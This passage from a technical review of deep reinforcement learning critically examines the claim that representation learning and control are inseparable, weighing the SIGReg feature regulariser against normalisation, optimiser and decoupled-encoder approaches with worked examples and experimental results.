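Saheb Pasand and colleagues call this term representation drift and remove it, arguing that their regulariser holds the features to a fixed distribution. This is awkward for the argument that features and control are inseparable, because that argument relies on the two changing together, and the theorem covers only the case where the spread of the features has stopped changing.

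Features can also move without changing their covariance. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variance 1, and the target equals the first, so w* = (1, 0). If further training swaps the features, their covariance and the targets stay the same, but w* becomes (0, 1), and the readout has to relearn its weights. In the theorem, ḃ includes this movement as well as drift in the targets. Isotropy does not slow this movement.

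The theorem also assumes that the targets don't depend on the current readout. This is reasonable with a frozen target network, but PQN has no target network. For example, if a single feature equals 1 in the current state and 2 in the next, with no reward, γ = 0.9 and a readout weight of 1, the prediction is 1 and the target is 1.8. Raising the weight raises the target faster than the prediction, so the weight grows without limit if the agent trains only on this transition. This happens even though the variance of the feature in the training data is 1, as isotropy requires. Isotropy doesn't prevent the instability because it constrains only the features of the states in the batch, not how they relate to the features of the next states.

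Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem supports a bounded tracking error that returns to zero only if the targets stop moving. Saheb Pasand and colleagues conclude that zero error is a stable equilibrium, with bounded and decreasing error, but zero isn't an equilibrium if b keeps changing. In the isotropic example, the contraction term outweighs the drift term only when the error is larger than 0.05. Below that, drift pushes the error back up.

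They also argue that an upper bound on the drift term grows with the condition number of the covariance, the largest variance divided by the smallest. The bound is correct but loose. With constant covariance, Σ⁻¹ḃ is the speed of the best readout, and the condition number cancels out. A low-variance feature needs faster-moving weights to express the same change in the targets, but that depends on its own variance, not the largest one.

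The theorem applies to plain gradient descent, and a different optimiser would change the result. If the optimiser multiplies each gradient by Σ⁻¹, the contraction term becomes −2e, which is equally strong in every direction however uneven the features are. Second-order optimisers, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to rescale their steps, approximate this. So the tracking argument supports correcting the optimiser for the features' shape about as well as it supports changing the features.

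### Why the tails should be Gaussian

Isotropy only fixes the variances. Two sets of features can have the same covariance while one of them occasionally takes extreme values. Saheb Pasand and colleagues want to rule out those extremes, and their argument uses a property of the Gaussian distribution called Stein's lemma. For any smooth target function y(φ) that doesn't grow too fast, features with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero satisfy

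b = Σ · (average of ∇y)

For any other distribution, b has an extra term, the average of y times a residual that is zero only for a Gaussian. They argue that this term makes the drift fluctuate more, so Γ̇ is positive more often.

This step is weaker than the case for isotropy. In the theorem, b is an average over the whole distribution, so it has no sampling noise. An additional term could also offset the others instead of adding to their fluctuations.

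The argument works better for an agent that learns from small batches. Suppose a single feature φ has variance 1 and the target is exactly w*φ. The gradient from one example is 2φ²e, where e is the error in the weight, so its noise depends on how much φ² varies. The gradient's variance is 8e² for a Gaussian feature and 20e² for a heavier-tailed Laplace feature, so extreme feature values make learning noisier. But a feature that is always +1 or −1 would produce no noise of this kind, so the reasoning supports light tails in general rather than the Gaussian specifically. Saheb Pasand and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions have tails as light. They prefer the Gaussian partly because it has the highest entropy for a given covariance and partly because it is a convenient training target.

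They also simulated the readout's task on its own. A linear model learned by stochastic gradient descent to match weights that changed abruptly after 100 and 200 steps. After each change, the error fell to zero, smoothly for isotropic Gaussian inputs and with spikes for isotropic Laplace inputs. Recovery was slower when the largest variance was ten times the smallest, and slower still when it was a hundred times. Recovery was worst when the inputs had both unequal variances and heavy tails, and in some runs the error never returned to zero. The simulations, in 2, 8 and 32 dimensions, support the theory for fixed inputs, but they don't include a network that changes its own features.

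### How SIGReg shapes the features

To push features towards this shape, Saheb Pasand and colleagues add a term to the agent's loss. Balestriero and LeCun devised it for images and named it Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, or SIGReg. At each update it works as follows:

1. Draw random directions in feature space, 16 in these experiments.
2. Project every feature vector in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers z per direction.
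3. Measure how far each list is from a Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed variance.
4. Add up the discrepancies, multiply them by a strength λ, and add the result to the value or policy loss.

The method relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, which implies that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projections onto every direction are Gaussian with the same variance. Sixteen directions are far too few to establish this, but the method draws new ones at each update.

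The comparison in step 3 uses the *characteristic function*, the average of cos(tz) + i·sin(tz) over the batch, at several frequencies t. For a Gaussian with variance 1, it equals e^(−t²/2), which is 0.61 at t = 1. If the features have collapsed so that every projection is zero, the average is 1, and the squared discrepancy at t = 1 is 0.15. If half the projections are +1 and half are −1, the variance is right but the shape is wrong. The average at t = 1 is 0.54, so the squared discrepancy is only about 0.004, but at t = 3 it is about 1. Saheb Pasand and colleagues use eight frequencies, up to a maximum of 5.

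SIGReg is a weak detector of collapse in small batches. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 feature vectors that filled only some of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted all the batches that filled 48 dimensions, and 90 per cent of those that filled 32. Adding more projections didn't help. When a batch fills 48 dimensions, the variance along a random direction has a variance of about 0.010 across directions. The sampling noise in a batch of 256 has a variance of about 0.008, so the two are hard to tell apart. With 1,024 vectors, the noise falls to 0.002 and the test rejects the collapsed batches. The PQN agents in the Atari experiments trained on batches of 128.

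A weak signal can still add up over many updates. At the end of training on Amidar, the effective number of directions was 17.9 with the stronger setting of SIGReg, compared with 1.3 without it. This is still far from full isotropy, which would give a value of 256 in a layer with 256 features, the size used in the original DQN. Any benefit in the experiments therefore comes from features that are less collapsed, and it is unclear whether full isotropy would be better.

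### Image labels that keep changing

Saheb Pasand and colleagues' simplest neural-network experiment involves no reinforcement learning. A network learns to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The experimenters shuffle the labels at intervals, so the targets change while the images stay the same. They ran the test with three optimisers: Adam, its variant RAdam, and Kron, a second-order method. The figures below summarise all of training, so they reflect how quickly the network recovers after a shuffle as well as its final performance.

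| Optimiser | Training accuracy, without and with SIGReg | Feature rank, without and with | Dormant neurons, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33.0%, 50.0% | 149, 263 | 18.5%, 0.4% |
| RAdam | 29.8%, 42.8% | 149, 252 | 12.6%, 0.6% |
| Kron | 62.6%, 72.7% | 167, 252 | 7.9%, 0.9% |

SIGReg improved every measure with every optimiser, which is good evidence that shaping the features helps when targets change abruptly. But in the same table, changing the optimiser raised accuracy more than shaping the features did. This is evidence against giving the features the central role, and it is consistent with the tracking equation. Kron without SIGReg reached 62.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.0 per cent for Adam with SIGReg, even though Kron's features had a much lower rank and many more of its neurons were dormant.

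### Results on Atari and simulated robots

Saheb Pasand and colleagues ran their main test on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. They compared agents by the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. Adding SIGReg to PQN improved this measure on 51 games, with a mean gain of 889 per cent and a median gain of 138 per cent.

The median is a better summary than the mean here, and it still shows that the typical game's area more than doubled. The 29 games at or below the median gained at most 138 per cent each, so the other 28 must have gained at least 1,660 per cent on average for the mean to reach 889. Percentages this large usually arise when the baseline barely learns. A 100-point improvement is a gain of 1,000 per cent over a baseline of 10 points, but only 10 per cent over a baseline of 1,000.

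The PQN baseline may also have been weak, which would leave more room for any improvement. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) introduced PQN in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* and found that it outscored PPO on a selection of ten Atari games, but in Saheb Pasand and colleagues' experiments, PPO's baseline scores were significantly higher than PQN's.

With PPO, SIGReg improved 39 of the 57 games, with a mean gain of about 25 per cent. Both figures are inflated because the experimenters chose the strength of SIGReg separately for each game. They tried λ = 0.2 and λ = 1 and kept whichever gave the larger area under the curve, while the baseline had only one setting. If SIGReg had no effect, the better of two attempts would still beat a single attempt about two-thirds of the time, or in 38 of the 57 games, which is almost exactly the PPO count. With PQN, SIGReg improved 51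 games, well above what selection alone would produce, so that improvement is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The evidence that SIGReg helps PPO is stronger in Isaac Gym, a robot control simulator that runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel. On four tasks with five runs each, PPO with SIGReg learned faster at the start, trained more steadily and reached higher final returns than PPO alone.

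#### Whether the Gaussian shape matters

Saheb Pasand and colleagues compared several regularisers on ten Atari games to find out which property helps. *Whitening* pushes the covariance towards the identity matrix, which makes the features isotropic without controlling their tails. Other versions of SIGReg push the features towards a Laplace or logistic distribution, both of which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The comparison also included *weight orthogonalisation*, which keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and doesn't act on the features directly.

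| Regulariser | Games improved, PQN | Mean gain, PQN | Mean gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (standard SIGReg) | 9 of 10 | 305% | 7.9% |
| Laplace | 9 of 10 | 234% | 3.2% |
| Logistic | 9 of 10 | 209% | −0.8% |
| Whitening | 9 of 10 | 144% | 4.4% |
| Weight orthogonalisation | 9 of 10 | 219% | not reported |

The Gaussian version had the highest mean for both agents, as the theory predicts. A penalty on the length of the feature vectors gave no average gain with PQN, so keeping the features small isn't enough.

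But every method in the table improved scores in nine of the ten games with PQN, and a single game could account for the differences in the mean. The Gaussian version leads the Laplace version by 71 percentage points, a gap that a gain 710 points larger in one game would produce.

Tail weight also does not easily explain how whitening ranked. If light tails mattered most, forcing the features to have heavy tails should do worse than whitening, which leaves the tails alone. But with PQN, the heavy-tailed Laplace and logistic versions both beat whitening. Unless the whitened features had even heavier tails, some other difference between SIGReg and whitening must account for part of the gap. With PPO, whitening beat both heavy-tailed versions, as expected if light tails help, but only by a few per cent.

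Weight orthogonalisation acts on the weights and recovered much of the gain, which bears on step 5 of the argument. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, also locate the problem in the weights. They found that when targets keep changing, a layer comes to stretch some directions far more than others. A gradient passing back through the layer then shrinks if it points in a direction the layer stretches little, which slows learning in the earlier layers. To counter this, they periodically limit the stretching factors. On simulated control tasks, this method coped much better than the unmodified agent as the number of updates per step of experience rose, although the unmodified agent scored higher at one update per step. They did not compare the method with SIGReg.

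#### Better-spread features without better play

Saheb Pasand and colleagues give another reason to think the shape of the features matters. They examined Kron and an architecture with additional skip connections, which Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed to keep gradients from fading. Both made the features more nearly isotropic and Gaussian, although neither was designed to. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that such methods work partly for this reason. If so, SIGReg is a faster way to get the same effect. With PQN, training ran at about 9,300 steps per second with SIGReg and 1,600 with Kron, although Kron's mean gain was larger, at 1,404 per cent.

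The PPO results don't fit this explanation well. Kron again brought the features closer to an isotropic Gaussian, raised their rank and reduced dormancy in almost all of the ten games examined. But it improved performance in fewer than half of the full set of 57 games, and the mean change was −2.6 per cent.

SIGReg's failures support the same conclusion. On Freeway, where rewards are rare, SIGReg lowered both agents' scores, and PQN's collapsed completely. Yet the features spread out as intended, from an effective 1.4 directions to 35. On Pitfall, the effective number of directions rose from 1.0 to 28 while PQN's score fell. Both increases are larger than the one on Amidar, where SIGReg helped. PQN also did worse with SIGReg on Private Eye, another game with rare rewards, and on the visually simple games Robotank and Bowling.

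Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may distract the network when rewards are rare or when a game needs only a few features. This is plausible because SIGReg produces a gradient at every update, whether or not the agent has received a reward. The features then spread out over whatever varies on the screen, which may have little to do with the value of an action.

Some researchers limit features to fewer directions from the start. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, cite growing evidence that the information an agent needs for good values and policies is low-dimensional, and they use a fixed projection to confine the agent's features to a small subspace. The two approaches are compatible if the agent spreads its feature variance evenly within the subspace, but they differ on whether unused directions are a loss.

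### Why PQN gained more than PPO

PQN gained more from SIGReg than PPO did, and this difference could show which kind of drift SIGReg helps with. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that PQN gained more because it relies on bootstrapped estimates and replayed experience, while PPO learns from fresher data.

The part about replay does not match PQN's design, because Gallici and colleagues built PQN to work without a large replay buffer. In these experiments, PQN collected 4,096 transitions with its current exploration policy, trained on them twice and discarded them. PPO collected 1,024 transitions and trained on them four times. PQN made 64 updates on each collection and PPO made 16, so PQN's data became slightly older in terms of updates, but neither agent stored nearly as many past transitions as DQN, which keeps a million. Gallici and colleagues also tested PQN with a buffer of that size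 and found the same final performance.

Bootstrapping is a better candidate explanation. PQN's targets depend heavily on its own current value estimates, with no target network to slow their changes, and those estimates also determine how it acts. PPO's value targets depend more on the rewards it received, and its policy has a separate output. But Saheb Pasand and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't involve drift. PPO's features were already closer to an isotropic Gaussian and its scores were higher, so there was less to improve. Separating these explanations would require changing one part of an agent at a time, for example by adding a target network to PQN and measuring whether the benefit of SIGReg shrinks.

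None of these experiments tests whether representation learning and control are inseparable. In every Atari and Isaac Gym run, with or without SIGReg, the agent learned its features and behaviour together, so there is no agent with separately learned features for comparison. SIGReg needs only a batch of feature vectors, without rewards, actions or values, so a designer could also apply it to a detached encoder, a feature network that receives no gradient from the value or policy loss. If such an encoder performed as well as the jointly trained network, features would still need the right shape for a moving objective, but the agent would not have to learn them through control.

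## The view that drift is harmless if the network stays trainable

Other researchers attribute the problems in deep RL to specific faults in network training. They hold that a network can adapt to changing data and targets as long as gradients reach every layer, units still respond to their inputs and outputs stay in a manageable range. Drift can cause these faults, but they can also arise on a fixed task, and standard training tools can repair them. On this view, the agent needs no regulariser such as SIGReg, because a trainable network will learn whatever features its current targets require.

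### Moving objectives that converge

A moving objective can be harmless. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, point out that even ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss f has one. With θₜ for the current weights and η for the learning rate, the next weights are the ones that minimise

θ·∇f(θₜ) + (1/2η) ‖θ − θₜ‖²

The first term decreases as the weight moves downhill, and the second penalises large moves. Suppose f(θ) = θ², η = 0.1 and the current weight is 1. The gradient is 2, so the objective is 2θ + 5(θ − 1)², which is smallest at 0.8. The gradient there is 1.6, so the next objective is 1.6θ + 5(θ − 0.8)², which is smallest at 0.64. The weight converges to zero, the minimum of f, even though the objective changes at every step.

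Here, though, all the objectives come from one fixed f. Value learning generally has no such f, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to analyse. They therefore ran experiments to test whether its drift is harmful.

Fu and colleagues chose eight problems, including gridworlds, a pendulum and a cliff walk, with few enough states to calculate the correct values exactly. They trained small networks to learn these values by fitted Q-iteration. For the tests on drift, they computed every target exactly and trained on all states and actions, which removed errors due to limited data.

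To control the speed of the targets, they held the data distribution fixed and blended each new target with the current estimate:

smoothed target = α · (usual target) + (1 − α) · (current estimate)

With a table of values, each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − α + αγ. For γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 0.1, so halving the error takes about 7 rounds at α = 1 and 69 at α = 0.1. The slower setting is worthwhile only if fast targets destabilise the network. In most cases they didn't, and α = 1 gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, had slightly better final performance with slower targets.

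They measured data drift as the *total-variation distance* between successive data distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When the corridor agent switches from walking left to walking right, its data change from an equal split between squares 1 and 2 to an equal split among squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is a distance of 0.75.

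This distance correlated very little with returns across different ways of weighting the data. Giving more weight to states with large errors caused the most drift but still performed well. Weightings that covered many states did best. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that replay buffers help mainly by limiting overfitting and widening coverage rather than by slowing drift. The estimates diverged in only 0.9 per cent of their runs with networks.

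These results show that drift need not ruin returns, but the problems were small. Every state was available throughout, so data drift changed only each state's weight in training. In a large game, the agent also meets new kinds of screens. Fu and colleagues measured returns and value errors, not the rank of the features or the network's plasticity, so they would have missed damage that had not yet affected play.

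One result from Fu and colleagues even supports the concern about features. Small networks ended well short of the best solution they could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on bootstrapped targets must be able to represent every value function on the way to the final one. The three-state chain showed the same difficulty, but a large network in a small problem can represent all these functions.

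### Targets with a large mean

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, identify a more specific fault by revisiting a simple game in which a DQN agent loses plasticity. The agent sees a photograph, earns 1 point for naming its category, and then sees another at random. With γ = 0.99, the right answer is worth 100 under the best policy and a wrong one 99. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so nearly all of the change in the targets is a rise of 99 shared by all answers, but the agent needs only the difference of 1 to choose between them.

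Lyle and colleagues tested whether the size of the targets could do harm without drift. They trained networks on fixed random targets between −1 and 1, plus a constant offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32. They then gave each network new random targets, with either the same offset or none. In both cases, the larger the first offset, the worse the network fitted the new targets. Enlarging the targets while keeping their mean at zero had no such effect.

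The networks stored the offset in their features, although the readout's bias weight, a constant added to its output, could have stored it. Every image had nearly the same large value along one direction of the features. Without normalisation, the largest singular value of the features, which measures their size along the strongest direction, was about 10³ for targets with a mean of zero and 10⁸ for targets with a mean of 100.

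The tracking equation shows why this slows learning. A large constant feature makes Σ, the average of φφᵀ, large in the offset direction. Suppose Σ has a value of 100 in that direction and 1 in a useful direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the readout error in a direction with value v by 1 − 2ηv, so the error in the offset direction shrinks only if η is below 0.01. At η = 0.005, that error disappears in one step, but the error in the useful direction takes 69 steps to halve.

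The experiment shows that a network can lose plasticity without drift, as the trainability view holds. But the cause was an uneven feature covariance, which Saheb Pasand and colleagues want to prevent, so the experiment also supports paying attention to the features.

#### Where large targets come from

In deep RL, value learning itself produces the large targets. The photograph game never gives a reward above 1 point, but bootstrapping raises the mean target to 99 over many updates. The growth can also reinforce itself. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a feedback loop and stops it by dividing the loss by the squared spread of the current value estimates. This rescales the gradients without changing the solution the agent is looking for.

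Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tracked the growth of value estimates in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with separate policy and value networks. They trained 64 agents that differed only in random seed on a simulated walking task. In 31 of them, the loss or the value estimates exploded within 80,000 steps. In 78 per cent of comparable pairs, the agent whose estimates grew faster in the first 10,000 steps of learning failed sooner. On a four-legged task, the figure was 98 per cent.

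Bu and colleagues, who deliberately used very wide networks without normalisation, saw such explosions far more often than Fu and colleagues did. With networks of standard width and smaller batches, none of 24 runs on the walking task exploded in 40,000 steps, even with four times as many updates per step.

Target drift makes the targets large, so blaming their size instead of drift leaves out part of the cause. But a remedy can work without stopping the drift. Lyle and colleagues had the network output probabilities over a grid of possible values. A target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4, and the network learns to match these probabilities. It can then predict 99 without large features. In the photograph game with γ = 0.99, this *categorical loss* appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely, which layer normalisation had not done.

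### Abrupt and gradual change

The speed of a change also matters. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and replaced between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time, making smaller replacements more often so the total relabelling was the same. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm, while replacing 10 per cent led to a much faster decline.

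In a related test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all the labels change at once. Just after the change, the network is confident and wrong, so the gradients are large, and many of them push a unit's input down for every image. The optimiser, Adam, takes larger steps when its running average of past squared gradients is smaller. That average is still small from the end of the previous task, so the first steps are far too big. Units that output zero for negative inputs can then receive negative inputs for every image and stop learning. Resetting Adam's averages when the labels changed roughly halved the number of these dead units, so much of the damage came from the outdated averages.

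Liu and Mou (2026) compared sudden and gradual transitions in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* When they replaced all the MNIST labels at once for each new task, a four-layer network's training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, they first blended each old label into an even distribution over the ten digits, then blended that into the new label. With 50 small steps per transition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With only two steps, it still declined, though less than with sudden changes.

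They also prove that gradient descent can follow a changing task if each change is small enough. In the proof, a change turns the loss f(x) into f(Wx), where x is the network's weights and W is a matrix close to the identity. Such a change moves the minimum without raising its value. They therefore assume that a solution as good as the old one is always nearby, which new labels or value targets don't guarantee.

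#### Shuffled labels as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

Liu and Mou argue that tests with sudden changes may exaggerate plasticity loss. Some of the evidence on deep RL comes from such tests, so it may exaggerate the loss too. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) periodically shuffles image labels "to mimic the bootstrap dynamics of deep RL", and Creus Castanyer et al. and Saheb Pasand et al. use a similar test.

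Bootstrapped targets usually change less at a time than shuffled labels do. In round 2 of the corridor calculation, only two of the ten targets change, and both new values follow from rewards the agent has already found. A soft target network would spread even these changes over many updates. The gains from SIGReg on shuffled labels came under sudden, unrelated changes, so they may not carry over to deep RL.

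But change in deep RL isn't always gradual. A hard target-network update can change many targets at once, and PPO replaces its whole batch of data each round. Gradual change can also do harm if it continues in one direction. In the photograph game, the mean target climbs over many updates, and the agent still loses plasticity. Liu and Mou ran no RL experiments, so their results don't show which kind of change matters more in RL.

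### Normalisation and weight decay

Lyle and colleagues tested several repairs and found that combining *layer normalisation* with *weight decay* worked best on image tasks. Layer normalisation takes the values in one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values (2, 4, 6) become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so do (200, 400, 600), so the inputs to later layers can't keep growing. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, penalises the squared size of the weights.

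Normalisation and weight decay complement each other. If the weights feeding a normalised layer grow tenfold, the layer's output stays the same, but the gradient becomes ten times smaller, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) cites this drift in the effective learning rate as a reason some normalised agents fail to benefit from more updates. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing so large.

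In Lyle and colleagues' tests, networks using both methods tended to improve over 20 successive image tasks, including tasks with new labels, altered images and added categories. In a longer test, some of these networks still reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy after 200 relabellings.

Liu and Mou found that adding weight decay to a four-layer network with layer normalisation did not slow its loss of accuracy. A larger network with skip connections and batch normalisation stayed near 100 per cent accuracy with weight decay. The benefit of combining normalisation with weight decay therefore seems to depend on the architecture, and perhaps on the strength of the weight decay.

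In Lyle and colleagues' RL experiments, only layer normalisation helped. On 57 Atari games, it modestly improved Rainbow and C51, a value-learning agent that predicts a distribution over 51 possible returns. It also improved SAC on almost all the simulated control tasks tested. Weight decay didn't help C51 on a subset of the Atari games, and stronger penalties interfered with learning. In the game they examined closely, the weights were far too small to cause the problems seen on image tasks.

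Other agents depend much more on normalisation. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies agents that learn corrections to an existing controller. Without normalisation, the value network failed almost completely on a peg-insertion task. Two kinds of normalisation both worked well, with little difference between them.

Stable training does not guarantee good learning, though. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of SAC agents on the walking task, with layer normalisation in the value network of one agent in each pair. Training exploded in 17 of the unnormalised agents and none of the normalised ones. But in the 15 pairs where neither exploded, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

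### Learning without a replay buffer or target network

PQN works without a replay buffer or target network. Gallici and colleagues replaced them with many copies of the game running in parallel, targets that depend less on bootstrapping, and layer normalisation. If drift were the main problem, an agent with no replay buffer or target network should do badly.

The parallel games provide varied data without a store of old transitions. In a common Atari configuration, PQN plays 128 games at once for 32 steps each. The targets are *λ-returns*, which the agent computes backwards from the end of each stretch of play:

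Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ λ Rₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

With λ = 0, this is the usual one-step target. A larger λ relies more on the rewards that the agent received. In Gallici and colleagues' Atari tests, λ = 0.65 did best by a clear margin. The three-state chain shows how this changes the drift, if the agent fits its targets exactly in each round:

| Round | One-step targets for states 1, 2, 3 | Targets with λ = 0.65 |
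|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.59, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.71, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

Both columns end at the same values. But with one-step targets, the network temporarily has to fit a gap of 0.9 between states 1 and 2, while with λ-returns the gap never exceeds 0.24. The λ-return targets still move, but the features don't have to change as much along the way.

#### How layer normalisation stabilises bootstrapping

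Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation with a small weight penalty can make value learning converge without a target network. The main idea is visible in the readout. Let v be a small change in the readout weights. It changes the current prediction by a = v·φ(s) and the next state's estimate by b = v·φ(s′), so the target changes by γb. Learning is stable if the average of

γab − a²

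is negative for every v. In the earlier example of instability, the feature was 1 in the current state and 2 in the next, with γ = 0.9. The expression is then 1.8v² − v² = 0.8v², which is positive, so errors grow.

The expression can't exceed (γb/2)², whatever a is. Without normalisation, b can be arbitrarily large, because nothing limits the features of the next state. The version of layer normalisation in the proof keeps every feature vector's length at 1 or less, so b is at most the length of v. The expression is then at most (γ/2)²‖v‖², or about 0.2‖v‖² for γ = 0.9, and a modest weight penalty can cancel it. The network's curvature is a second source of instability, but its effect shrinks as the network gets wider.

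SIGReg does not limit the features of the next states in this way, whereas layer normalisation applies to every state the network processes.

The proof assumes a fixed data distribution, so it covers moving targets but not data that change as the policy improves. It also requires a sufficiently wide network, and the solution it guarantees may not be close to the true values.

PQN matched Rainbow's median score on Atari in about one-fiftieth of the training time, although it needed somewhat more frames, and it reached human-level scores on 40 of the 57 games. Removing layer normalisation made it significantly worse. On Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make value learning diverge, layer normalisation provided most of the stability and the weight penalty made only a small difference.

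PQN shows that an agent can learn well without the usual methods for slowing drift. This doesn't quite show that drift is harmless, because PQN's λ-returns also make the targets less disruptive.

### Depth, width and vanishing gradients

Layer normalisation isn't always enough to keep a network trainable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues made PQN's network deeper and wider and found that only the shallow versions scored well on two Atari games. In the deeper ones, the gradients almost vanished, more neurons became dormant and the rank of the features fell.

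Gradients can vanish because the signal from the loss passes back through one layer after another. If each layer halves it, only 1/64 remains after six layers. But networks of every size trained well on CIFAR-10 images with fixed labels, so depth alone did not cause the failure. When the experimenters shuffled the labels during training, the shallow networks partly recovered and the deep ones collapsed.

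Creus Castanyer and colleagues passed the output of the image-processing layers directly to every later layer, which gives gradients a short route back, and replaced the usual optimiser with Kron. Together, these changes improved PQN on 90 per cent of the Atari games, with a median gain of 83 per cent.

The changes also helped offline agents, whose data never change, including on a maze task where most of the original methods had largely failed. SimBa, an architecture designed for large networks, already has layer normalisation and skip connections, but it still performed worse as it grew until the experimenters switched its optimiser to Kron.

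This is good evidence for the trainability view, because the changes leave the sources of drift in place and alter how the network learns from its errors. But it also shows that drift isn't harmless by default, since the same deep networks trained well on fixed labels.

Combining layer normalisation, skip connections and the Kron optimiser improved PPO on 84 per cent of the games, with a median gain of 31 per cent. Saheb Pasand and colleagues found that Kron alone improved PPO on fewer than half of the games, so the optimiser probably doesn't account for most of the combined benefit.

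### Stale statistics and more updates

A 2026 result on *batch normalisation*, which normalises each unit across a batch of inputs, shows how drift can do harm through an implementation detail. When a network makes predictions outside its training updates, it usually relies on running averages from earlier batches. In deep RL, those averages can become outdated as the network and its data change.

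Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested batch normalisation with C51 on 26 Atari games. When the target network used running averages, which drift had made inaccurate, batch normalisation cut the area under the learning curve to 48 per cent of the unnormalised agent's. When the target network used statistics from the current batch instead, the area rose to 154 per cent. Between these two settings, performance improved steadily as the running averages followed the current batch more closely.

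Normalisation also let agents learn more from each step of experience. C51 without normalisation, or with layer normalisation alone, improved as updates increased to two per step and got worse beyond four. With batch normalisation and weights held at a fixed length, the area under the curve at eight updates per step was 11.5 times that of the baseline, which made one update every four steps. It stayed at that level at twelve updates per step. The agents with fixed-length weights also had a decaying learning rate, so normalisation may not account for the whole gain.

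PQN reached a final human-normalised score of 4.59 with batch normalisation and 4.14 with layer normalisation. With a categorical loss, both versions scored about 4.67. The choice of normalisation may therefore matter less once the loss can handle large targets, which would fit Lyle and colleagues' findings.

### Normalisation also reshapes the features

In the trainability view, normalisation is a way to keep a network learning, but normalisation also changes the network's features. In Palenicek and colleagues' C51 experiments, the unnormalised network had the most dormant neurons and the lowest effective rank. They describe this as a pattern, not an explanation of the normalised networks' higher scores. Still, it raises the possibility that normalisation and feature shaping are partly the same remedy.

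The methods differ in how much they constrain:

| Method | What it controls | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The mean and spread of one input's values across units | The same vector for every input |
| Batch normalisation | The mean and variance of each unit across inputs | Identical signals in every unit |
| Whitening | The variance in every direction | Extreme values |
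| SIGReg | The whole distribution, approximately | Features unrelated to reward |

Agents usually apply the two kinds of normalisation before a layer's activation function, so even these constraints hold only loosely for the features themselves.

PQN normalises its layers by default, but in Saheb Pasand and colleagues' experiments its features still collapsed, and adding SIGReg, which shapes the features directly, improved its scores on most games. This is the best evidence against relying on layer normalisation alone. It doesn't show that features need direct shaping, because Kron, which acts on the optimiser, gave PQN a larger mean gain.

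Bu and colleagues found that badly degraded features don't always stop an agent from learning. On a simulated running task with 16 updates per step, more than three-quarters of the value network's units were dormant, but the value estimates stayed bounded and the returns kept rising. Periodically resetting the value network still gave higher final returns in all six paired runs, so the degraded networks were trainable but not learning as well as they could.

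## The view that features can be learned apart from control

If moving value targets distort the features, a designer can stop training the features on those targets. Several groups have tried this by training the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an observation into features, with a different loss and using the agent's usual value or policy loss only for the layers above it. If such an agent performs as well as a jointly trained one, representation learning and control are separable in practice, contrary to what Saheb Pasand and colleagues argue.

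In many of these experiments, the encoder includes only the image-processing layers, and the layers between it and the readout still learn from rewards. These experiments therefore test whether control has to shape most of the network, which is a weaker question than whether it has to shape the final features.

### Fixed features and convergence

The mathematical case for separation starts with fixed features. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analysed temporal-difference learning, which moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They proved that it converges if the agent follows one fixed policy, trains on the states that policy visits, and estimates values as a linear function of these features.

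The stability condition from Gallici and colleagues' analysis shows why. It requires the average of γab − a² to be negative for every small change v in the readout weights, where a and b are the resulting changes in the current and next estimates. In the long run, an agent with a fixed policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so a² and b² have the same average. Since ab is never larger than (a² + b²)/2, its average can't exceed the average of a². Therefore

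average of (γab − a²) ≤ −(1 − γ) · average of a²

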